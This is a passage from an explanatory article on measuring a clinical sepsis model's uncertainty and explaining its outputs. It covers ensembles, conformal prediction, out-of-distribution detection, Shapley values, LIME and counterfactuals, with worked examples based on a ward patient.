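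A neural network has thousands or billions of unknown weights, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over them. *Variational inference* replaces it with a simpler distribution, typically a bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* moves randomly through the possible weights, spending more time on those that fit the data. It comes closer to the true posterior but takes far more computation. A network can usually fit its training data in many different ways, and the simpler approximations tend to cover only one of them and its close variants, so they understate epistemic uncertainty. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Bayesian neural networks have consistently done worse in benchmarks than plain ensembles.

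A *Gaussian process* applies the Bayesian idea to whole curves instead of weights. The developer chooses a formula for how quickly the similarity between two cases falls with the distance between them. Suppose the variance is 1 before any data arrive, the similarity at distance d is e^(−d²/2), and there is one exact observation. The remaining variance is then 1 − e^(−d²), which is 0 at the observation itself, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. So for a case unlike the one observed, the uncertainty is almost as high as it was before the observation.

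The weak point is how the formula measures the distance between patients. If it gives a small distance for patients who differ greatly, the variance will be too low. Distance is hard to define for hospital records because they mix measurements, codes and gaps that have no obvious common scale. The exact calculation also needs about a thousand times as much computing for ten times as many training patients.

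The *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) is a hybrid that needs much less computation, little more than one ordinary run per patient. It is a neural network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process. A constraint on the earlier layers makes the network less likely to give very different inputs nearly the same internal representation. However, SNGP is still based on only one way of fitting the training data.

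### Ensembles and dropout

The five retrained sepsis models form a *deep ensemble*. To build one, developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, average their predictions, and treat the spread as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Five members need five times the computing and storage of one, and adding more brings little further benefit. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, because separate training runs end up at different solutions. They also caution that much of the apparent advantage comes from the additional computing.

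All the ensemble's members learn from the same patients, though, and a different sample of patients would have produced different models. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, measured the variation that an ensemble misses as a result. They generated artificial data from a known curve and trained a ten-member ensemble on one dataset. They then drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble's spread reflected only the randomness in training and was smaller than the variation among the 200 networks trained on the new datasets.

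Reseeding can miss much of the variation in a model's output. In Miller and Blume's simulations, a neural network's output varied over a range more than three times as wide when the training patients changed as when the seed changed. A ward that relied on reseeded copies could therefore see a fairly narrow range around 0.40, even though training on another year's patients would have given quite a different number. Training each copy on a different random resample of the records captures some of this variation, but Jiménez and colleagues found that it still understated the total.

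The spread also would not reveal a mistake that every member learns from the data, such as predicting low risk for patients with asthma from the old pneumonia records.

Some ensembles reduce computation by sharing most of their weights between members. In BatchEnsemble, for example, each member applies its own small set of multipliers to a common network. Gillis and Trappenberg cite recent evidence that these members behave almost identically, so the method loses most of the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful.

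*Dropout sampling* needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally stop using dropout after training. For dropout sampling, they keep using it and run the same patient's record through the network perhaps 50 times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the outputs serves as the prediction, and their spread serves as the estimate of uncertainty.

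This method needs no extra training, but each prediction takes 50 runs. The runs use variants of one network that tend to resemble each other, so the spread is often too small, particularly for cases far from the training data. The spread also depends on the share of units the developer chose to switch off, so a different setting can change the reported uncertainty for the same patient and data.

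### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* doesn't ask why a model is uncertain. It takes any trained model, looks at how large its errors have been on other cases, and builds a range wide enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate. The *split* version keeps some cases out of training for this purpose. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts a patient's lactate for the next morning and wants ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time:

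1. Set aside 99 patients whom the developers did not use in training. These are the *calibration cases*.
2. Record the size of the model's error for each of them.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is 0.6 millimoles per litre.
4. For a new patient, add and subtract 0.6. If the model predicts 2.0, the range is 1.4 to 2.6.

The 90th smallest error is the right one to use because the new patient brings the total from 99 to 100. If nothing sets the new patient apart from the other 99, the new error is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which is exactly when the range contains the true value. Using the 89th error, which is closer to 90% of 99, would give only an 89% chance. The 90% chance holds even for a poor model, but its ranges will be wider.

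It does assume *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the 100 patients would make no difference to the probabilities. The assumption fails if the hospital calibrated on surgical patients and uses the model on a medical ward, or if the laboratory has since changed its equipment. It also fails if many calibration cases come from the same few people, as can happen if the hospital counts each of the 96 scores a patient can receive in a day as a separate case.

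Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over patients and over possible sets of calibration cases. With only 99 calibration cases, a particular hospital's true coverage will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points. Coverage can vary even more between patients. In the simplest version, every patient gets the same margin of 0.6, which may be far too wide for a stable patient and too narrow for one who is deteriorating. Versions that estimate a separate width for each case help, but they do not guarantee 90% coverage for an individual patient.

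High average coverage can mean little when an event is rare. For a yes-or-no event such as sepsis, the method returns a set of answers that can contain "sepsis", "no sepsis", both or neither. On a ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis, a procedure that always returned only "no sepsis" would be right for 98% of patients. It would exceed the 90% target but miss every patient with sepsis. Coverage therefore also needs to be checked separately for particular groups of patients.

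### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

An *out-of-distribution case* is one unlike those the model was trained on. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal such a case, and so can a detector that measures how far the inputs lie from the training data. Checking each input separately isn't enough, because two ordinary values can form an unusual combination.

Suppose that in the training data the two figures of a blood pressure reading, the peak and the low point between beats, have a correlation of 0.8. The ward patient's peak is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and the low point is 1.8 below it. About 7% of patients lie that far out on either figure, so neither looks odd alone. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account. For two inputs with standardised values z₁ and z₂ and correlation r, its square is:

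D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

With z₁ = 1.8, z₂ = −1.8 and r = 0.8, this gives:

D² = (3.24 + 5.184 + 3.24) / 0.36 = 32.4

If the training values follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 99.9% of patients have a squared distance below 13.8, so 32.4 is far outside the usual range. If both figures had been 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the squared distance would have been 3.6, which is unremarkable, because the two figures normally rise and fall together. The difference between their standardised values has a standard deviation of only about 0.63, and here that difference is 3.6, or 5.7 standard deviations.

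A flag like this is a reason for the ward to check the reading first, since a typing error could produce the same pattern, but the flag doesn't show that the 0.40 is wrong.

The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained models on the chemistry of white wines and tested whether detectors could pick out red ones. Mahalanobis distance did so almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. They then deliberately made distance uninformative by selecting red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, and its AUC fell to 0.54. A classifier trained on examples of both colours still separated these wines with an AUC of 0.95, because the red wines had unusual combinations of features that a single distance could not capture.

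With neural networks, detectors can also miss an unusual patient because they often measure distance in the network's internal representation instead of the raw inputs. The network may have discarded the information that made the patient unusual because it didn't help predict the outcomes in the training data.

Some changes don't show up in the inputs. If the hospital introduces a treatment that halves the rate of sepsis among patients with a certain record, those patients will look as familiar as ever, but the model's probabilities for them will be twice as high as they should be. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that better engineering won't fix this, because even the best possible detector of unfamiliar cases compares only how common an input is in the new data and in the old, and doesn't use the relation between inputs and outcomes.

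### Can anyone separate the two uncertainties?

Some researchers have criticised the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and their criticism affects whether a hospital should show two uncertainty figures or one. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) wrote *Position* with chatbots in mind, but their objections begin with much simpler models. In one case, only two models still fit the data. They are equally plausible, but one gives the event a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. The entropy formula gives a disagreement of 1 bit, the highest possible value. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible would put it close to its minimum, since only two are left. Those who measure it by distance from the training data could not calculate it without knowing where the data lie.

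Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship leaves errors that no amount of data will remove. Some researchers call these errors aleatoric for that reason, while others do not because a more flexible model would remove them.

Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues that estimated both kinds of uncertainty with a wide range of methods. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. At 0.999, the second estimate adds almost no information to the first. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated exactly.

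Jiménez and colleagues describe a more dangerous failure. Their artificial curve swung rapidly up and down in a region with almost no noise. The networks failed to fit it, and their errors appeared as high aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty was low because the ensemble's members all missed the curve in the same way. Both estimates were wrong, and a doctor who saw them would conclude that the outcome was a matter of chance and that the model had nothing left to learn. Larger networks may make this worse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that in large models the epistemic estimate can shrink towards zero as size increases.

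*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes abandoning the aleatoric-epistemic split and starting from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong. In a 2026 reply, quoted by Alamri, Caprio and Brown in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), Sale and colleagues defend the distinction and attribute the failures to particular mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues treat uncertainty measures as following from the chosen model and scoring rule. Their derivation includes the average entropy, the disagreement, and a third term, the mismatch between the model and reality. Nobody can compute that third term from the model's outputs alone, which is a good reason to compare probabilities with outcomes even when the first two terms are low.

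Other replies are experimental. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains the two estimates in separate parts of a network, one to predict the model's errors and the other to predict how ambiguous a case is. This greatly reduced the correlation between them on five benchmarks without loss of accuracy. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its epistemic estimate helped identify wrong predictions, while its aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong ones. The aleatoric estimate followed disagreement among human labellers, but only where the data recorded that disagreement. A sepsis record contains one outcome per patient and no labels from several people, so it is not clear how a hospital would use this method.

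Paplhám and colleagues question whether a high correlation between estimates of ambiguity and avoidable error is a fault. They used 10,000 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, to estimate how ambiguous each picture was and how much avoidable error a model made on it. These two quantities had a correlation of 0.87, because models made most of their avoidable errors on ambiguous pictures. Estimates that rise and fall together may therefore be accurate. But current methods gained little from producing both estimates. On two other datasets, where avoidable error and total error clearly differed, using both estimates brought the typical method 4% closer to the ideal on one and 9% closer on the other than using the better estimate alone.

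Wizgall and colleagues tested the claim by generating artificial outcomes for the inputs of 13 real datasets, using known functions and known noise so that they could calculate both uncertainties exactly. The true correlation between the two averaged 0.42. All but one of the methods whose correlations they list came within 0.15 of that figure, so the entanglement was milder than the earlier study had suggested. But the result depends on what counts as epistemic uncertainty. When the researchers included the model's systematic error, the estimates of every listed method were more entangled than the true uncertainties, in most cases by 0.1 to 0.4. Every method also tracked the spread of plausible functions better than the model's full avoidable error, as Jiménez and colleagues would have predicted. The tests covered only numerical predictions, so a model that outputs a probability of sepsis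 might behave differently.

I think the distinction holds up better under this than the numbers do. Wide disagreement is informative because something as arbitrary as a seed has changed the answer, but narrow disagreement may reflect a shared error, a shared dataset or a large network whose copies have converged. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound, which would make the tight ensemble's 0.001 bits a minimum.

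### Which methods hold up when the data change

Hospitals most need an uncertainty estimate when their patients stop resembling the training data, but recent comparisons differ on which method to use then. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles highest overall, based mostly on evidence from image recognition. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025) reached a different result using hospital records.

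The researchers compared an ensemble of eight networks with a set of four SNGP models at predicting deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data, using a dataset of 21,139 patients. The two performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.858 and 0.855. The researchers then corrupted test records in two ways and counted how many the uncertainty estimates failed to flag. When they replaced entries with random numbers, the ensemble missed 1.6% of the records and SNGP missed 0.6%. When they swapped in real entries from other patients, so that each value was plausible but the combination might not be, the ensemble missed 33.7% and SNGP missed 22.3%.

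Both figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the threshold was low enough to flag 30% of the unaltered patients too. However, some of the altered records contained only a few foreign entries and may have been hard for anyone to recognise. A simpler experiment may explain why the ensemble did worse. The researchers trained 27 small networks on points arranged in vertical stripes and tested them in the empty gaps between the stripes. The networks mostly agreed with each other there, so measuring their disagreement flagged almost none of the unfamiliar points, while SNGP flagged all of them.

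The wine test supports both sides. When the red wines lay far from the training data, SNGP and a related Gaussian-process method scored 0.98 and a deep ensemble scored 0.97. After the researchers matched the wines for distance, the ensemble scored 0.67 and the two Gaussian-process methods about 0.54, hardly better than guessing. A method that measures distance will detect patients who are far from the training data, while one that measures disagreement has some chance of detecting patients who are unusual in some other way.

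Success at spotting unfamiliar cases is not good evidence that a method measures epistemic uncertainty well. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods on the photographs by how well each identified avoidable error, and again by how well each detected foreign images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the foreign images resembled the originals and 0.04 when they did not. Random variation in training does not explain the mismatch, since repeating the avoidable-error test with new seeds gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.93 with the first. The avoidable-error ranking also had a correlation of 0.96 with a ranking by how well each method chose which predictions to withhold.

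A hospital that wants to send doubtful scores to a doctor should therefore test a method on that task, using its own records and the changes it expects, such as a new laboratory or a new patient group. A vendor's figure for detecting foreign images would be weak evidence that the method can pick out the sepsis scores most likely to be wrong.

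## Explaining why the model gave this output

When the nurse asks why the score is 0.40, the nurse wants to know why it is 0.40 rather than the low figure they expected. Philosophers call such a question *contrastive* and the expected alternative the *foil*. The foil determines which true statements count as an answer.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine struck this year rather than in other years, but not why it struck India rather than another country with the same drought. The Indian government's failure to store enough food may explain that. Lipton proposes that a good answer cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil, the case it is compared with. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, but only if Jones did not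 have syphilis too. Likewise, a high lactate can't explain why the software flagged this patient and not the one in the next bed if both have it.

Miller (2017) found much the same in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that drew on more than 250 publications, many from psychology. People mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, and they expect one or two causes instead of the full list. For example, they say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the air, which is there at every launch. Some philosophers Miller cites deny that every why-question has a foil, because a person may be curious about the whole causal chain, but they agree that people typically ask contrastive questions when an event is unexpected, as it was for the nurse.

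Lipton did not settle how to weigh the differences between a case and its foil. Real cases usually differ from their foils in several ways at once, and some of the differences may have opposite effects. A patient's record, for example, differs from a typical one in dozens of entries, so someone has to decide how much each difference counts.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

An *attribution* divides the gap between an output and a reference output among the inputs. Suppose the ward's model has only three inputs, and that the reference is a typical patient to whom it gives 2%. The model works in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and adds up a contribution from each input:

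| Input | Typical patient | Ward patient | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | | −3.9 |
| Lactate (mmol per litre) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 per mmol | +1.6 |
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 17 | 22 | 0.2 per breath | +1.0 |
| Antibiotic order | No | Yes | 0.9 if present | +0.9 |
| Total | | | | −0.4 |

A log-odds of −3.9 corresponds to a probability of 2%, and −0.4 to 40%. The lactate contributes most. A breathing rate of 22 is easy to overlook in a patient who looks well, so it may be what the nurse had missed.

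On this scale, each contribution is the input's weight multiplied by its difference from the typical patient's value. On the probability scale, a contribution depends on the sequence in which the inputs change. If the antibiotic order changes first, it raises the probability from 2.0% to 4.7%, or 2.8 points when calculated from the unrounded values. If it changes last, it raises the probability from 21.4% to 40.1%, or 18.7 points.

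The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, resolves this by averaging over every possible order. It was designed to share out a joint payoff among players, and here the players are the inputs. The share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and n is the number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest have the typical patient's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The antibiotic order adds 10.7 points if it follows only the lactate and 6.7 if it follows only the breathing rate, so its Shapley value is:

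(1/3 × 2.8) + (1/6 × 10.7) + (1/6 × 6.7) + (1/3 × 18.7) ≈ 10 points

The lactate receives 17 points and the breathing rate 11. Together the three make up the 38 points between 2% and 40%.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method that explains a model's output with Shapley values. It showed that only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions: the contributions add up to the output, an absent input has a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination of inputs.

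Shapley values don't show *interactions*, which are effects that appear only when inputs occur together. Suppose a different model adds 1.3 for this lactate alone, 0.7 for this breathing rate alone, and another 0.6 when both are present. The Shapley calculation credits the extra 0.6 to whichever of the two is added second, so averaging over the orders gives each of them half. The lactate's value is then 1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6 and the breathing rate's is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, the same as in the original model. But if the lactate were normal, the original model would give 12% and the other 9%.

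### How the reference case changes the answer

The attribution above answers the question "Why 0.40 and not the 0.02 of a typical patient?" Other comparisons have other answers, although neither the patient nor the model has changed:

| Foil | What accounts for the difference |
|---|---|
| A typical patient, at 2% | Lactate +1.6, breathing rate +1.0, antibiotic order +0.9 |
| The patient in the next bed, at 21%, with the same lactate and breathing rate but no antibiotic order | Antibiotic order +0.9 |
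| The same patient this morning, at 20%, with the same lactate and antibiotic order but a breathing rate of 17 | Breathing rate +1.0 |

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) tested how the choice of comparison group changes an attribution, using a model of loan defaults. The model gave one high-income applicant a 28% risk of default, too high for a loan. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, the attribution assigned 10 percentage points to recently opened accounts and none to credit score, income or debt. When the applicant was compared with only those the lender would have accepted, recently opened accounts received 11 points, and credit score, income and debt received 2, 2 and 3. A rejected applicant wants the second comparison, but software often makes the first by default.

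Averaging over many reference cases can also hide an important input. Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals on average, but it was the largest contributor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the forecast compared with some hours and lowered it compared with others, so these effects cancelled out. With a sample of 100 reference cases, the average was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) therefore treats the reference set as part of the question instead of a technical setting. An attribution is incomplete without a named reference, so the ward's screen would need to state whom it compares the patient with.

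The method also needs a way to fill in the inputs that are absent from a set. It can draw their values from random patients, but this can produce combinations that no real patient has. If it draws only from patients who resemble this one in the remaining inputs, an input the model doesn't use can receive credit. Merrick and Taly show this with an imaginary removals company whose hiring model selects men and doesn't use lifting ability. In the company's data every good lifter is a man, so lifting well identifies an applicant as male. For a man who lifts well, the original definition of SHAP gives sex and lifting equal credit, which would hide the discrimination from an auditor.

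Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. They also show that a redundant input can change the results. Suppose the hospital stores the same lactate result in two fields, and the method treats either field as enough to reveal it. In the model with the interaction, each lactate field would receive 0.75 and the breathing rate 1.1. The breathing rate would then rank first, even though the model's output for each patient is unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the versions give such different results that the proof of uniqueness loses its meaning.

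That criticism is fair as it applies to the proof, so a vendor's claim that its method is "mathematically unique" is no reason to trust the list of causes on the screen. Some attributions can still be useful, because a hospital can remove much of the ambiguity by naming its reference patient and grouping duplicate inputs.

### When an input echoes a doctor's suspicion

Unlike the other two inputs, the antibiotic order records something a doctor did. Without the order, the log-odds would be −1.3 and the output 21%. If the doctor ordered antibiotics because they suspected an infection, part of the 40% may reflect a suspicion that staff on the ward already had.

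Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues looked for this effect in the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also left out scores from after the first sign that staff might suspect sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Such a sign came before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the stays with sepsis.

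The earlier scores were also based on less data, which may account for some of the fall. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

The second version of the model seems much less dependent on such signs. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before staff had shown any suspicion, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 without that restriction. One possible reason they give for the first version's poor results is that it used antibiotics as an input.

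Laboratory values can also reflect clinicians' judgment, since somebody has to order the test. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* cites several reports in which the mere availability of a test result was associated with illness. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the AUC under one definition of sepsis fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order, but excluding predictions made after orders for antibiotics and blood cultures did not lower it. An attribution cannot separate the result of a lactate test from the decision to order it.

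Some developers include such inputs on purpose. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes a model whose developers did so because they had found that clinicians' actions improved its performance. This is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, because patients whose doctors are worried are at higher risk, and the 40% may be well calibrated. But it gives less new information to a nurse who already knows about the antibiotic order.

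However, the 21% is what this model would give if the order were missing from the record, not a corrected risk. A model trained without antibiotic orders would probably give more weight to the lactate and the breathing rate, and its output for this patient could well be higher than 21%.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. For the nurse, the useful version is often "What would have kept the alert silent?" The alert fires at 5%, a log-odds of about −2.94, so the total would have to fall from −0.4 by more than 2.5. No single contribution is that large, but a pair might be:

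| Inputs set to the typical patient's values | Output |
|---|---|
| Lactate | 11.9% |
| Breathing rate | 19.8% |
| Antibiotic order | 21.4% |
| Lactate and breathing rate | 4.7% |
| Lactate and antibiotic order | 5.2% |
| Breathing rate and antibiotic order | 9.1% |

Only normal values for both lactate and breathing rate would bring the patient below the alert line. The nurse can therefore recount the patient's breaths and request a second lactate test. If both come back normal, the alert came from two inaccurate readings or from a problem that has passed.

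Changing the lactate and the antibiotic order instead, though, leaves the patient at 5.2%, just above the threshold. A hospital with its threshold at 6% would have two valid explanations, and a model with dozens of inputs can have thousands for a single output. Software usually searches for the smallest change that reaches the target, but which change is smallest depends on how the software weighs a unit of lactate against a breath per minute.

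Counterfactuals are also easy to misread as advice. Cancelling the antibiotic order would lower the score to 21%, but the patient would be just as ill and without treatment. A sedative might slow the breathing and lower the score while making the patient worse. The table shows how the model responds to different records, which may be quite different from how the body would respond to the treatments that produce them.

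### Local approximations and similar patients

The ward's model is simple enough to write on a card. For a large neural network, a developer can instead build a simple model that imitates it near one case. The best-known method is LIME, short for *local interpretable model-agnostic explanations*:

1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record, each with some inputs switched to typical values.
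2. Run every copy through the original model.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the real record.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the results.

In Lundberg and Lee's notation, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The first term measures the mismatch between g and the original model f, with π giving more weight to nearby copies. The second penalises complexity, which keeps the explanation short.

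LIME's explanation depends heavily on which altered copies count as near the real record. Suppose LIME explained the ward's probabilities and gave weight only to the real record and the three copies with a single change. The simple model would attribute 28 points to the lactate, 20 to the breathing rate and 19 to the antibiotic order. These add up to 67, although only 38 points separate the patient from the typical one, so the model would predict an impossible probability of −27% for the typical patient. It is accurate for small changes to the real record but not for larger ones.

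Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, and they prove that one choice makes LIME return Shapley values. With three inputs, this choice gives equal weight to all six partly altered copies and forces the simple model to match the 40% and the 2% exactly. LIME would then credit the inputs with 17, 11 and 10 points, as before. Both sets of numbers are valid, since the larger ones show how far the score would drop if one finding turned out to be false, and the smaller ones divide the whole gap among the three inputs.

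Another approach shows the operator similar past cases instead of weights. Preece, Armstrong and colleagues (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, class this as a *post-hoc explanation*, which justifies an output without showing how the system works. The ward's software could find the 20 earlier patients whose records most resemble this one and report that 8 of them developed sepsis. Nurses already reason from remembered patients, so they need no training to understand this. But 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 60%, and which patients count as similar depends on a measure that someone has to design. The nurse's foil suggests that a better display would set these patients beside others who looked just as well but received low scores.

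The training cases that most influenced an output may not be the patients most similar to the current one. *Influence functions* estimate how a prediction would change if a particular training case were given more or less weight. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that training cases with a strong influence on a prediction also make it more uncertain. If the 0.40 depended heavily on three old records with mistaken diagnoses, a developer could use influence functions to find them, but a nurse would have little use for the result.

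### Models that are readable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that hospitals and courts should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones. She reasoned that an explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some cases, and the operator can't tell which. She also disputed that readable models are generally less accurate. She had found little difference in accuracy when the inputs are meaningful measurements, and she expected that at least one of the many equally accurate models for a dataset would usually be readable.

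The readable pneumonia model built by Caruana and colleagues shows the benefit, since they could see that it rated asthma as protective.

Accuracy remains the main objection to readable models. They have done less well on images and free text, which don't arrive as a few meaningful measurements. The evidence from predicting sepsis with hospital records is hard to interpret. The first version of the Epic model was a logistic regression, which a person can read, and the second combines too many decision trees for anyone to follow by eye. Wong and colleagues found that the second was better at all four health systems, where the first had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But Epic had also dealt with earlier problems in the model's design and let each hospital tune the new version on its own patients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability. The first version also shows that a simple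 formula is not enough, because the model was proprietary and nurses couldn't read its unpublished weights.

Another objection, from Preece and colleagues, is that doctors prescribe some drugs because there is solid evidence that they help, even though nobody fully understands how they work, and a public body could adopt an AI system on similar grounds. This is a good argument for using a model in general, but it helps less with an unexpected output. A model that works well on average is still wrong about some patients, and the nurse needs to know whether this patient is one of them.

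With only three inputs, the ward can follow Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model without losing accuracy. For a model with hundreds of inputs, a hospital can train an interpretable model alongside the opaque one and compare their accuracy on its own patients. If the difference is small, the interpretable model is the better choice because its explanation shows how it actually computed the output.

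### Explaining the uncertainty

The operator may also want to know why the model is unsure. Take the spread ensemble, whose five versions gave the patient anything from 0.15 to 0.65. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a way to trace such a spread to the inputs. A developer computes an attribution for each version separately and then measures how much each input's contribution varies between versions. On the ward, the result might be:

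| Version's output | Lactate | Breathing rate | Antibiotic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | +1.6 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.40 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| 0.55 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| 0.65 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +1.9 |

The model versions disagree only about the antibiotic order. Perhaps the training data mixed orders for suspected sepsis with routine orders before surgery, and each version learned a different compromise between the two. The nurse can settle the question for this patient by asking the doctor what the antibiotics are for. In a real ensemble, several contributions would vary together, so their separate variances would not add up to the variance of the output.

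Combining many versions of a readable model into an ensemble can make it harder to interpret, because their average has no single set of weights to read. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) suggests using one readable model for both the prediction and its explanation, and using the other versions only to measure how far they differ from it.

Counterfactuals can also help explain why a model is uncertain. *Getting a CLUE* (2020) introduced a method for finding input changes that would make the model more certain. It uses a second model, trained to generate realistic records, to keep the altered case plausible. Often more than one change would work, so *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set.

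For a nurse, the most practical explanation of uncertainty is the name of a missing test. For example, a patient whose estimated probability is 0.40 might not have had two tests. The first would move the probability to 0.10 or 0.70, with equal chances, and the second to 0.35 or 0.45, also with equal chances. Both pairs average 0.40 because, in a sound model, the average estimate after a test equals the estimate before it. The entropy is currently 0.97 bits. It would average 0.68 bits after the first test (a reduction of 0.30, calculated from unrounded values) and 0.96 bits after the second. The first test is therefore worth ordering, but the second would barely reduce the uncertainty.

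*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes a sepsis tool that works on this principle. When its uncertainty exceeds a set limit, the tool recommends the laboratory test expected to reduce it most. In a simulation that began without laboratory results, the tool selected 9.6% of the results and performed nearly as well as with all of them. The simulation drew on tests that doctors had already ordered, so the benefit might be smaller on a live ward. The calculation also leaves out cost, delay and discomfort, which a hospital would have to weigh separately.

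### Choosing a method by the question

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles and notes that earlier research sorts explanations by the question they answer, such as "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to". Sorting them this way also works on the ward, because most of the methods above fail when used to answer a question they don't address.

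| Operator's question | Suitable method | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Why this score and not the one I expected? | Shapley attribution against a named reference case | Leaving the software to choose the reference |
| What would have kept the alert silent? | Counterfactual | Reading the changes as treatment advice |
| How much depends on this one reading? | Recomputing with that reading changed, or LIME | Extending the answer to very different patients |
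| What happened to patients like this one? | Similar past cases | Treating 20 patients as a precise rate |
| How does the model treat all patients? | Readable model | Taking its weights for causes of illness |
| Why do the model's versions disagree? | Attribution for each version | Assuming that agreement means accuracy |
| What should we measure next? | Expected reduction in uncertainty | Ignoring the cost and delay of the test |

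*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) extends these methods to models that predict several related quantities at once. It applies Shapley values to the entropy of a prediction instead of the prediction itself. A hospital that predicted sepsis and kidney failure together could then ask which inputs make each risk uncertain and which make the two risks rise and fall together.

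*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) argues for withholding attributions and counterfactuals when epistemic uncertainty is high, and reporting only that the model lacks relevant training. In one test on glass samples, the case being explained lay far from the training data on the two inputs that the attribution ranked highest, so the ranking had little basis. On the ward, the same rule would replace the list of contributions with a warning when a patient is unlike any in the training data. That seems right for the nurse, who might otherwise take the list as a sign that the model had been trained on similar patients. The developers should still see the withheld attribution, because a faulty input can trigger the same warning, and the attribution may show which input is at fault.

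## Testing whether an explanation can be believed

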